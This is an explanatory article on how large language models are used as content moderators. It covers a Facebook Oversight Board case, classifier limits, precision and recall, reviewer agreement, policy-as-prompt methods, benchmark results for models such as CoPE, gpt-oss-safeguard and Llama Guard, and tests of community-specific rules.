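# Large language models as content moderators: explanations, customisation and cost

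## What content moderation involves and how automation reached language models

Content moderation is the work of checking what people post online against a platform's rules and acting on posts that break them. Platforms may remove a post, put a warning screen over it, limit how far it spreads, or suspend the account. Large platforms handle billions of items a day (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023, *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*), so software has long done part of the work and people the rest. Since 2023, platforms have begun to give some of this work to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text, follow written instructions and answer in words. An LLM can take a platform's written rules (its policy) and a post, and return a verdict on whether the post breaks the rules.

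### One post, from report to reversal

In January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, posted on its Facebook page that a Taliban spokesman had announced the reopening of schools and colleges for women and girls. The post drew about 300 views. Facebook's handling of it is on record because the case reached the Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against Meta, Facebook's owner, and makes binding rulings on individual posts. The steps below come from the Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022).

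On January 20 a Facebook user clicked "report post" but did not finish the form. The click triggered a classifier, a fairly small model trained on labelled examples to score posts for one fixed category of violation. The score indicated a possible breach of Meta's policy on dangerous organisations, and the post went to human review. Posts wait for review in a queue that Meta orders by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

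An Urdu-speaking reviewer removed the post the same day. The policy forbids "praise" of designated terrorist organisations, including the Taliban, but allows users to report on them. When a user's intention was unclear, Meta removed the post by default, so users relying on the exception had to make clear that they were reporting.

Meta treats every violation of this policy as severe, so the page's administrator received two strikes, one standard and one severe, and the page received two more. The administrator could not publish new public content for three days, and for a longer period could not go live or use Meta's advertising products. Penalties for most violations are lighter. Meta's *Restricting accounts* sets out a warning for the first strike, loss of particular features from the second to the sixth, and then posting bans that lengthen from one day at seven strikes to 30 days at ten.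 However, users can lose their account the first time they post child sexual exploitation content, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*.

The administrator appealed on January 21, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer agreed with the first. Under the procedure in Meta's *Appealed content*, the post then stays down; a third reviewer looks at it only if the second thinks the removal was wrong. Meta's systems also placed the post in another queue meant to catch wrongful removals, but fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers served that queue and the post's priority score was too low, so nobody reviewed it. Meta looked at the post again only after the Board picked the case. It then concluded that the post was permitted news reporting and restored it on February 25.

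The Board asked how two reviewers could have made the same mistake. Meta could not say, because it required reviewers to record the category of violation but not their reasons.

### Who does what

Policy writers decide what a word like "praise" covers. They write both the public rules and internal guidance for reviewers, and the Board found much of the problem in the internal guidance. One example there counted as praise any content that "seeks to make others think more positively about" a dangerous organisation, which a factual report of schools reopening might well do. The Board recommended deleting the example.

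Human reviewers apply the rules. They usually work in a platform's operations department or for an outside vendor that the department manages, according to TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles*, a guide from the field's professional association. Platforms want thousands of reviewers to make the same decision on the same post, so they write black-and-white rules for frontline staff and largely forbid discretion, as *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small model built to apply policies, explains. Meta gave the Board a similar reason for preferring that its reviewers not infer what a user meant. Hard cases can go to specialists or the policy writers, a step called escalation, which Meta's *How review teams work* describes for posts where context matters. But escalation is slow and reaches only a tiny fraction of decisions.

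Quality auditors recheck a sample of past verdicts to measure how often reviewers were wrong. They look for harmless posts that reviewers removed (false positives), violations that reviewers passed (false negatives), cases where reviewers applied the wrong penalty or rule, and technical faults, such as a review screen that left out part of the post. Sometimes they slip already-judged posts back into the queue to see whether the verdict is the same. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, which describes these methods, treats appeals as another source of evidence, inexpensive but skewed, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those whose posts were removed. Rechecking can also miss errors when two reviewers work from the same faulty guidance, since they can agree and both be wrong, as happened in the case of the Hyderabad newspaper.

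Engineers build the reporting forms, the review screens and the models, while data scientists estimate how much violating material is still on the platform. Their work depends on the reviewers, because Meta uses every decision its reviewers make to train its technology. The classifier can therefore reproduce mistakes that reviewers make consistently.

### Keyword lists, file matching and classifiers

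The simplest filters are lists of forbidden words. They are fast and easy to inspect, but they catch posts that quote an insult as well as posts that make one, and they miss creative misspellings.

File-matching software converts an image or video into a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files that people have already identified as forbidden. According to Kayyali (2025), *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, YouTube announced Content ID, for copyrighted material, in 2007; Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, for child sexual abuse images, in 2009; and several large companies announced a shared database of terrorist material in 2016. Matching finds copies and near-copies of known files but doesn't help with new material.

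Classifiers can deal with new posts. People label thousands of examples as violating or harmless, and training adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups. The platform then picks a threshold, the score above which it treats a post as violating. It may pick two, so that it sends posts with middling scores to a reviewer and automatically removes those with very high scores. Google and Facebook both announced classifiers for extremist content in 2017. A year later Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. That figure excludes content Facebook failed to remove. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a history for the digital-rights group EFF, put the next big expansion in 2020, when the pandemic reduced the human workforce and platforms relied on software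 to fill the gap. The arrangement outlasted the emergency, as they had warned at the time.

One limitation of classifiers is that they are not given the policy itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that they learn only the pattern in the labels, so they must be retrained when a rule changes. If Meta narrowed its definition of "praise" after the Taliban case, for example, some posts that reviewers had labelled as violations would no longer break the rule. The model would still enforce the old definition until people relabelled those posts and engineers retrained it.

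The other limit is that classifiers give a score without a reason. A reviewer who receives a post marked 0.87 for support of terrorism does not learn which sentence or policy clause produced the number. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by authors at Google, lists this among the main weaknesses of the older models, along with their trouble with sarcasm and coded language. Classifiers are fast and cheap to run, however, and OpenAI concedes that one trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its own policy-reading model.

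### Precision, recall and specificity

Three measures describe how well a moderation system works. Recall is the share of violating items that the system flags. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it passes. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the policy.

Take 10,000 posts, of which 100 violate, and a system with 90% recall and 95% specificity.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
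|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 flagged posts, only 90 are violations, so precision is about 15% despite 90% recall and 95% specificity. Most of the people whose posts this system flags have done nothing wrong. This happens because there are so many harmless posts that wrongly flagging 5% of 9,900 produces far more flags than catching 90% of 100 violations. Raising precision to 50% at the same recall would require a specificity of about 99.1%.

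Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not reveal the problem. It is about 95% here, while a system that flagged nothing would score 99%. Kayyali warns that a platform that boasts of a "99% accurate" classifier could mean any of several measures.

Precision also changes with the mix of posts. In a queue of user reports where 1,000 of 10,000 posts violate, the same system would flag 900 violations and 450 harmless posts, and precision would be two thirds. Precision on one stream of content is therefore a poor predictor of precision on another. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, because the system flags fewer harmless posts but also fewer violations. Meta announced a change of this kind in January 2025, when Zuckerberg said that its filters would require "much higher confidence" before taking content down.

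### Human verdicts as a yardstick

Every number in the table depends on knowing which 100 posts violate the rules. In practice, human reviewers make that judgment, and they often disagree.

Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *e* is the rate expected by chance, then kappa = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If reviewers agree on 80% of posts and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.5.

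Studies of moderation find about that level of agreement. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), agreement between annotators who sorted tweets for hate speech was 0.50 overall. For scams it was only 0.25 across languages, although annotators gave the same answer more than 97% of the time. Scams are so rare that nearly all the matching answers came from people passing harmless tweets. Written rules improve agreement somewhat. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook had censored, agreement was 0.52 when annotators applied Facebook's rules and 0.37 when they went by personal opinion.

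Working moderators also disagree with one another, which suggests that lack of practice does not fully explain the disagreement among research annotators. *The Gray Area* (2026), which draws on 4.3 million entries in Reddit's moderation logs, found that moderators disputed one case in seven among themselves. Agreement was also low on the hardest material. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two authors independently judged which verdict was better on posts where AI models had disagreed, and their kappa was 0.27. A low figure is unsurprising for posts that had already split the models, but these are also the sort of posts for which a platform most wants a reliable answer.

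For *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), Google researchers checked the accuracy of their own company's labels. Two researchers relabelled each of 500 comments that trained raters had already judged, and a third settled disagreements. At most 2% of the comments flagged under any policy appeared to have been flagged by mistake, while 8% of the comments that raters had passed appeared to be violations. The 8% is a rough figure because the researchers were not trained raters and could not see the surrounding conversation. Without that context, a comment like "Shoot that dirtbag horse!" could be a threat or could be about a video game.

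Even a much smaller error of this kind would make the scores in the table above unreliable. If reviewers had wrongly passed one in a hundred of the 9,900 posts labelled harmless, there would be 99 hidden violations, about as many as the known ones. If the system flagged all of them, its true precision would be 32% instead of 15%, and its true recall would be 95%. If it flagged none, its true recall would be 45%. The measured scores would be the same in both cases.

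Disagreement between reviewers can be useful to an auditor. Yang and colleagues propose computing kappa separately for each question reviewers answer. In their demonstration, it ranged from 0.65 on one question down to 0.09 on another, but the data were synthetic, so these values don't measure agreement among real reviewers. Still, a very low kappa on one question suggests that its wording needs work, and retraining the reviewers may not help.

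### The turn to language models

In August 2023 OpenAI proposed moderating with GPT-4, then its leading model. *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) described giving the model the policy text, comparing its verdicts with those of experts and refining the policy's wording where they differed. OpenAI claimed that this would cut the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. Models built to apply a supplied policy followed. Meta's Llama Guard accepts a policy in its prompt, the text given to the model along with the content. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 for anyone to download and run, and CoPE appeared that December. Meta said in January 2025 that it was using LLMs for a second opinion on some content before acting, and in 2026 it began the largest deployment so far.

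Perspective API, the best-known classifier of the earlier period, scores comments for toxicity. It is run by Google's Jigsaw unit, and publishers, platforms and researchers have relied on it. Jigsaw (2021) reported 500 million requests a day. The service ends on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and offers users no direct help in moving to a replacement. Chance and Chang (2026) write in *Policy Over Purpose* that many users are turning to LLMs that work from a written policy.

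Supporters of using LLMs for moderation promise three benefits. The first is explanations, since an LLM can write a rationale for its decision, while a classifier returns only a number. The second is customisation, since a platform, or a single community on it, could change what the model enforces by editing the policy text. The third is lower cost, since moderation would require fewer labelled examples and fewer hours of human review.

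## How a written policy becomes a model's verdict

The simplest way to moderate with an LLM is to put the platform's policy, a post and a question into one prompt. Practitioners call this policy-as-prompt.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose a neighbourhood forum uses the policy below. The policy's layout (a definition, violations, exceptions and borderline examples) follows *CoPE*, which describes the format the company Zentropi used to train its model of that name.

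> Threats of violence
>
> A threat is a statement that the writer will physically injure a real person, or a call for others to do so.
>
> Not allowed:
> 1. Stating an intention to injure someone.
> 2. Urging other people to injure someone.
> 3. Threatening injury if someone does, or fails to do, something.
>
> Allowed:
>
> 4. Quoting another person's threat in order to report or criticise it.
> 5. Wishing someone harm without stating an intention or urging anyone to act.
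>
> "I'll be outside your house with a bat" breaks rule 1. "I hope he falls off his bike" is allowed under rule 5.

A member posts: "My landlord left a note saying 'Pay by Friday or I'll break your legs.' If he turns up here, he's leaving in an ambulance."

The forum's software puts the policy into the prompt, then the post, then whatever context it has, such as the thread's title and the comment the member was answering. This context can decide the verdict. If the thread were about a film script, for example, the landlord would not be a real person and the definition would not apply. The prompt ends with the instruction, which here is to say whether the post breaks a rule, which one, and why.

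Rule 4 allows the member to quote the landlord's words "break your legs", even though they look like a breach of rule 3. The second sentence does break rule 3, because it is the member's own and threatens injury if the landlord comes back. A good answer would give the verdict "violation", cite rule 3 and point to the sentence about the ambulance.

A model could flag the post because of the landlord's words, or it could notice the quotation and wrongly excuse the whole post. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models apply supplied policies, found both kinds of mistake in recent models. Even GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a quoted or negated statement as the speaker's own view. A common mistake was to apply an exception because a single phrase resembled its condition, although the rest of the conversation showed that the exception did not fit.

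The form of the answer depends on the system. An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to each possible next token. CoPE produces one token, 1 for a violation or 0 for none. The platform can use the probability of a 1 as a score and set a threshold, much as it would with a classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before its conclusion, which takes longer but gives a reviewer something to check. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), that reasoning can include invented content that does not match the policy supplied.

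### Finding the gaps in a policy

Some moderators would leave the landlord post up because the member seems to be talking about self-defence. The sample policy has no rule on self-defence, so the model has to judge the post without guidance on that point.

The procedure OpenAI published in August 2023 is a way to find such gaps early. Policy experts choose a small number of examples and label them according to the policy. GPT-4 then labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasons, look for wording that allowed both readings, and rewrite it. They repeat this process until they are satisfied with the policy. Engineers can then use GPT-4's verdicts to train a much smaller model that can handle large volumes.

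In the landlord case, the experts might add an exception for people describing how they would defend themselves. They would then need to check that it did not also excuse "If he turns up, I'll be waiting with a bat." Disagreement can also arise because the model has misread a clear rule, and rewording the rule to suit the model may make it worse for human readers.

OpenAI gave no timings to support its claim that this cuts the time for policy changes from months to hours, and *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, a paper by Google researchers, notes that the announcement contained no experimental details. The drafting could plausibly take hours, since a model can relabel a few hundred examples quickly, but a policy that works on those examples is not ready for release.

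The experts have revised the wording until the model's verdicts matched theirs on one set of examples, so high agreement on that set is weak evidence of how the model will do on other posts. They need to test it on many fresh examples. Suppose 1% of posts violate the policy and the model catches about 90% of violations. To estimate recall to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, the platform would need about 384 violating posts. To find that many by random sampling, reviewers would have to label about 38,400 posts, which at 30 seconds each would take 320 hours. They can save time by concentrating on posts that the model flagged or was unsure about, but then they will see few of the violations that it passed with high confidence.

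The platform also has to find out what the edit changed. It can run the old and new policies on the same recent posts and have people check the posts that get different verdicts. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, recommends trying the policy in several plausible formats, because layout alone can alter verdicts. It also recommends comparing results between demographic groups and keeping a library of hard cases, such as satire and regional references. If engineers train a smaller model on the larger one's verdicts, they must test it separately, because it can pick up the larger model's mistakes and add its own.

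A platform could skip all this and publish within hours, but it would not know its error rates. OpenAI's later claim is more modest and easier to believe. In 2025 it said that Safety Reasoner, its internal moderation tool, lets it update policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier.

### New work for policy writers and engineers

When a platform trains a classifier and some annotators misread a rule, the many correct labels can outweigh their mistakes. Palla and colleagues point out that a mistake in a prompt is not offset in this way. If the writer leaves out an exception, the model makes every decision without it.

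More complete policies seem to help. Palla and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 texts, mostly requests for playlists, that moderators at a music platform had labelled. Average accuracy rose as the researchers added facts and examples to the policy descriptions, although some categories of violation benefited more than others. However, a wordier version of the policy with roughly the same information had the lowest accuracy of the versions they compared.

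Policy writers now have to learn how models respond to wording and how to measure errors, and engineers take on some policy work, often without training in it. An engineer who rephrases a clause to raise accuracy on a test set may also change what the platform forbids. Palla and colleagues suggest joint working sessions in the short term and expect a new job to emerge, that of an "AI policy translator" who works between the two teams.

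They also propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of each change to the prompt and the reason for it. Without one, a platform that discovers a wrongful removal may be unable to tell which wording was in use. Even with one, the platform may not know whether to blame the wording, the model, or the model's interpretation of the wording. Logging every small edit would be a burden, but small edits sometimes change verdicts, so it is hard to decide what to record.

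They also worry that platforms will start to choose rules because models can apply them. Zentropi, for example, left out of CoPE's training policies criteria that would require the model to judge whether a claim was true or what its author intended. That suits a rule against naming a drug for sale but not one against election lies, and it would have been awkward for Meta's ban on "praise" of terrorist organisations, where the writer's purpose mattered. Zentropi counters that having to spell out criteria may be valuable in itself. Platforms also wrote rigid rules for their human reviewers long before LLMs, so the pressure to choose rules that are easy to apply isn't new, though it may grow.

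Smaller platforms often have no policy writers. ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open safety tools, hosts "policy packs" that others can copy and adapt. They include a terrorism policy from the Christchurch Call Foundation and the set of teen safety policies, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, that OpenAI released with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Platforms still need to test a borrowed policy on their own posts.

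### What Google learned about prompts in 2024

The most detailed early evidence on what to put in the prompt comes from the Google study mentioned above. Its researchers used 50,000 English comments that company raters had already judged, with 10,000 violating each of four policies (hate speech, violent extremism, harassment and election misinformation) and 10,000 violating none. They tested two versions of PaLM 2, a Google model that is now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the design of the experiments is still useful.

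The basic prompt contained one policy as a numbered list, the comment, and the question of whether the comment violated the policy. With the larger model, accuracy ranged from 87.2% for harassment to 98.3% for election misinformation. Adding five hand-picked examples made little difference, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 1.2.

The researchers then had software choose the examples. For each comment, it searched the already judged comments for the ones closest in meaning and put three violations and two harmless comments into the prompt. These examples can include a new slur or the name of a recent attacker that appears nowhere in the policy. Compared with hand-picked examples, the retrieved ones raised the larger model's accuracy on harassment from 86.2% to 90.1% but lowered it on election misinformation from 98.7% to 98.2%. The smaller model's accuracy on election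 misinformation fell by five percentage points, so retrieval did not reliably improve results for every model and policy.

Retrieving past decisions also made the system dependent on their labels. When the researchers reversed the label on one of the five retrieved examples, the larger model's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.9% on hate speech, from 90.1% to 86.8% on harassment and from 98.2% to 94.0% on election misinformation. A platform that uses this method therefore has to keep the labels in its archive correct, and when a rule changes it must relabel old decisions, as it would for a classifier.

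Checking a post against each of a platform's policies separately takes many calls to the model, so the researchers put all four policies, 40 clauses in total, into a single prompt. Compared with separate prompts, the larger model's accuracy fell by 2.2 points on harassment, 2.6 on hate speech, 9.2 on violent extremism and 13.7 on election misinformation. Accuracy fell most on the last two policies in the prompt, and the researchers suspected that their position was the cause. They reported only one ordering, however, so the topics themselves could also explain the result.

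Even the best scores would be worse on a real platform, because half of the comments in each test were violations. On hate speech, the larger model with retrieved examples had 94.8% recall, 87.3% specificity and 88.2% precision. If only 1% of comments were hate speech, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 7%. The test comments were also short (half had 11 words or fewer), and accuracy declined on longer ones.

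### Models trained to follow a supplied policy

A general-purpose model given a policy in its prompt may still answer from what it learned in training about harmful content. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper on a model for moderating text and images, states that putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee that the model's judgment will adapt.

Ordinary accuracy scores can hide a model's failure to follow the policy. Suppose researchers test a model on 100 posts, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one, and the correct verdict changes for 20 of them. If the model ignored the policy, it could still be right both times about the other 80 posts and once about each of the 20, for an accuracy of 90%. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test for image moderation, uses a stricter measure that counts a pair of verdicts as correct only if both are right. By that measure, the model would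 score zero on the 20 posts whose correct verdict changes.

Meta's Llama Guard, a family of models for checking conversations with chatbots, is a long way from following whatever new policy a user writes. The 2025 version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and handles text and images. It returns a verdict and the category of any violation. Users can supply their own categories in the prompt, but Zhang and colleagues place Llama Guard among the models that developers typically train on a fixed list of risks.

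Researchers often summarise precision *P* and recall *R* as F1, which equals 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) and is high only when both are high. *CoPE* reports that the earlier Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of 83% on an outside hate speech dataset, close to GPT-4o's 84%. On Zentropi's own policies for sexual content, it scored only 60%. Everything it flagged was a violation, but it caught just 43% of the violations, as one would expect if its built-in definition were narrower than the policy.

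Zentropi trained CoPE with a method it calls contradictory example training, designed to keep the model from relying on a fixed definition of each subject. For each of seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, Zentropi wrote a moderate policy and four variations, from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects it then made three to five small edits to each version, such as removing one group from the list that a hate speech rule protects. The same comment was therefore a violation in some training examples and not in others, so the model could do well only by using the policy text.

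For this to work, each policy had to give a clear answer. The team had Claude 3 Opus reword every policy without changing its meaning, and a moderation tool based on GPT-4 labelled comments under both wordings. People reviewed only the comments whose labels differed, corrected the labels and clarified the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. This was much less work than labelling everything by hand, but Zentropi still found it "quite time consuming", which is another reason to doubt that policy changes take only hours. The method also missed any mistake the tool made under both wordings, because nobody checked comments whose labels matched.

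The team used the results to fine-tune Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. On policies and comments that were not in its training data, CoPE's F1 was 91% for hate speech and 90% for toxicity, compared with 87% and 75% for GPT-4o. The two tied at 88% on self-harm and at 84% on the outside hate speech dataset. CoPE's lowest score was 73%, on harassment, where GPT-4o scored 30%. Zentropi tested only English text, and the training method requires policies that people apply almost identically. Reviewers often disagree about real posts, so many existing policies would need rewriting first.

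OpenAI took a different approach, using reinforcement learning to train its internal Safety Reasoner, which was rewarded when its judgment under a policy matched that of human experts. gpt-oss-safeguard is a public version of the same approach. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lists two sizes, one with 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time, and one with 21 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active. The larger one fits on a single high-end graphics processor.

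In OpenAI's internal test, the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted only if the verdict was right under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5. The models OpenAI had built them from scored about 32%, so the special training clearly helped. The measure is strict, since a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten unrelated policies would score only about 48%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so readers can't calculate how often the models erred on each one.

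On ToxicChat, a public dataset of messages to a chatbot, GPT-5 scored slightly higher than the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, with an F1 of 81.0% against 79.3% and 79.9%. OpenAI also acknowledges that writing out the reasoning for everything on a platform would take too much time and computing power, so it first runs smaller classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner should examine.

### The 2026 successors

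Zentropi released its second generation, CoPE-B-A4B, in 2026. It has 25.2 billion parameters, with 3.8 billion active at a time, and accepts up to 256,000 tokens of policy and content, 32 times the earlier limit. CoPE-B-S1 followed in October. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) presents it as the company's best model at following changes in policy, an ability Zentropi measures with a "steerability" score.

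The table takes average F1 across seven subjects from Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, and steerability scores from the October announcement and Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026). A dash means Zentropi did not list a score.

| Model | Average F1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 0.777 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | – | 0.766 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.75 | 0.724 |
| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.81 | 0.634 |
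| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.516 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.75 | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.52 | 0.045 |

CoPE-B-A4B has the best F1 in the table, but GPT-5.4 and gpt-oss-120b are better at changing their verdicts when the policy changes. Its F1 lead over GPT-5.4 comes from one subject, toxicity, which Zentropi defines unusually narrowly as incivility towards other people in the conversation. CoPE-B-A4B scored 0.80 on that subject and GPT-5.4 scored 0.58. GPT-5.4 caught every violation but was wrong about more than half the posts it flagged, which suggests that it was using a broader idea of toxicity. Without that subject, both models average about 0.81. A platform might therefore see a large difference in accuracy between them if its definitions are unusual, but none if its rules are conventional.

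CoPE-B-S1 also addresses the problem Google had when it combined policies. According to Zentropi, when a model answers several questions in one prompt, its verdict on one policy can influence its verdict on another. The company trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep the answers independent while returning them all at once. Zentropi still advises users to rerun uncertain cases one policy at a time before taking a sensitive action, so the problem is not fully solved.

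Other developers have built similar systems, often called decision models, which score a set of possible answers without writing any text. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, describe one with 1.7 billion parameters that scores several categories quickly enough for live chat. It gains this speed by giving no explanation. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, try to keep part of the explanation with a 4-billion-parameter model that gives a short verdict naming the clauses broken. It runs about 11 times faster than a comparable model that writes out its reasoning, and its average accuracy on tests with supplied policies was 84.5%.

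Long policies with exceptions remain difficult even for much larger models. Zhang and colleagues wrote policies for 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots and asked models to list every rule that each conversation broke. The policies had three levels. At the first, the rules were independent. The second added exceptions and conditions, bringing the average policy to about 29 rules, and the third rewrote everything in invented terms so that models could not rely on familiar ideas of harm. The researchers tested some models first on the whole policy at once, then on one rule at a time with the related exceptions and conditions already organised. The table shows how often the models' lists were exactly right.

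| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Splitting up policies with exceptions raised gpt-oss-safeguard's score from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model could apply many of the rules but failed to combine them correctly. Splitting is therefore worthwhile for a platform using a small model, though someone must first work out which exceptions belong to which rules, and it multiplies the number of calls to the model. GPT-5.5 also improved on the policies with exceptions but did slightly worse on the independent rules.

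These figures make moderation look harder than it often is. Each conversation broke about six rules on average, and a model that found five of six would fail the test despite being right that the conversation violated the policy. The missing rule would matter mainly where penalties or notices to users depend on it. LLMs also wrote the conversations and policies and supplied the labels. Human experts agreed with the labels in more than 90% of the cases they reviewed, so some labels may be wrong. Still, many of the cases that platforms find hardest depend on exceptions, including the news report about the Taliban, and scores fell sharply when Zhang and colleagues introduced exceptions.

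No independent test yet compares all the leading models on the kinds of posts and policies that platforms have. Zentropi wrote the policies and ran the comparisons in which its own models did well, and the general models it tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. ROOST, which added CoPE-B-A4B to its collection of open models, reported that safety teams lack reliable benchmarks and that the problem is harder when policies are supplied to the model. Zentropi discourages using CoPE-B-A4B for high-stakes decisions without human review.

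## Adapting the model to different communities, laws and users

In principle, a model that follows a supplied policy can be customised to enforce another platform's policy, a community's own rules, a country's law or one user's preferences. The software may be much the same in all four cases, but different people write the rules, check the results and suffer from the mistakes.

### Four kinds of customisation

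A company that adopts a ready-made model for its own platform has policy staff to write the rules and auditors who can recheck a sample of the model's decisions. Mistakes affect users first, and then the company, which has to handle appeals and loses users.

Communities often have no such staff. On Reddit, volunteer moderators write rules for each community, or subreddit, in addition to the company's own. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) found wording that ranged from "Do not post users' personal information" to "Rule 1: don't be a dick". The volunteers also have to check the model's verdicts, usually in their spare time. When the model is wrong, members lose a post or have to read what it missed, and the volunteers have to answer the complaints.

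Legislatures write national laws and courts interpret them, but a platform's lawyers have to turn them into moderation instructions. German law bans the public display of Nazi symbols but makes exceptions for purposes such as art, teaching and news reporting, so an instruction to flag every swastika would misstate the law. Courts and regulators see few of the resulting moderation decisions. A platform that fears a fine for leaving illegal posts up has a reason to remove doubtful ones, which harms users whose posts were legal. *ChatGPT, can you solve the content moderation dilemma?* (Vargas Penagos, 2024) tested LLMs as moderators and identified several human rights problems, but the test was qualitative and gives no error rate for applying a country's law.

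People who filter their own feeds, or the comments on their own videos, write the rule, judge the result and live with most of the errors, though commenters are also affected when the filter removes their harmless remarks. A platform could also guess what a user wants. Kath and colleagues describe an experiment by Yao (2024) that gave GPT-3.5 a user's psychological traits, such as a tendency to self-criticism, before asking whether a message was harmful to that person. F1 rose by between 1.5% and 4.4%, but when the traits conflicted strongly with the content of the message, the verdict flipped in up to 9% of cases. Users would have trouble correcting such a filter because they didn't write its rule.

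### The same insult in three places

Consider the comment "Pathetic. You quit after one bad night."

In a support group for people giving up alcohol, a comment that shames a member for drinking again violates the group's rule, "Never shame anyone for a relapse". Missing the comment could do serious harm, so the moderators might accept quite a few wrongful removals to avoid that.

A gaming forum has the rule "Trash talk about someone's play is fine. Leave their life outside the game alone." Under this rule, trash talk about a player leaving his team is allowed if he left after losing four matches, but it is a violation if he had explained that he left because his father was in hospital.

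A news site might let readers criticise public figures harshly but not insult one another. Under an article about a minister who resigned after an election defeat, a comment that insults "you" is allowed if "you" means the minister, but breaks the rule if it answers another reader who has just said she is leaving the party.

The model therefore needs the thread as well as the right rule, and on the gaming forum it may also need an older thread. Even then, moderators may not apply the rule as written. Regulars on the forum may have insulted each other like this for years, much as members of a group may use a slur among themselves that they would not accept from an outsider. If the moderators step in only when the target is new, a model given only the written rule can't take that into account.

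### What each method requires

There are several ways to give a model this local knowledge.

| Method | Data | Skill | When a rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the prompt | The written rules, and labelled posts for testing | Clear writing and some knowledge of how models respond to wording | Edit the text and test again |
| Retrieving past decisions | An archive of correctly labelled decisions | An engineer to build the search | Relabel old decisions |
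| Fine-tuning on a small set | Hundreds of labelled posts per category | Machine-learning skills and suitable hardware | Relabel and retrain |
| Letting users build filters | A short description and about 20 labelled comments | Little technical skill, but time and attention | The user revises the filter |

Volunteers can edit a prompt without help, which makes it the most attractive method for communities. Researchers have also tested it the most.

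### Early tests of community rules

In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on comments from 95 subreddits. From each, they took 500 comments that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017, and 500 that moderators had left up. They gave the model the subreddit's description and rules and asked whether it would remove each comment, under which rule and why. In the median subreddit, accuracy was 63.7%, precision was 83% and recall was 39.8%. About 87% of all errors were comments that moderators had removed but the model would have kept.

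Results varied widely between communities. On r/movies, the model reached 82% accuracy and 95% precision. On r/askscience, where moderators need to know the subject, it caught only 11% of the comments that moderators had removed. Precision in a community with the median results would be about 24% if only 6% of comments broke the rules, instead of half.

*LLM-Mod* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 744 posts from nine subreddits. The model passed 92.3% of the 600 permitted posts but caught only 43.1% of the 144 violations. Its precision was 57%, and its accuracy was 83%, compared with 81% for a system that passed every post. The researchers deliberately made the test difficult by leaving out violations that a keyword filter could catch. The test was also partly artificial, because Reddit does not give researchers access to removed posts. The team wrote 47 of the violations itself and adapted another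 61 from ChatGPT's output.

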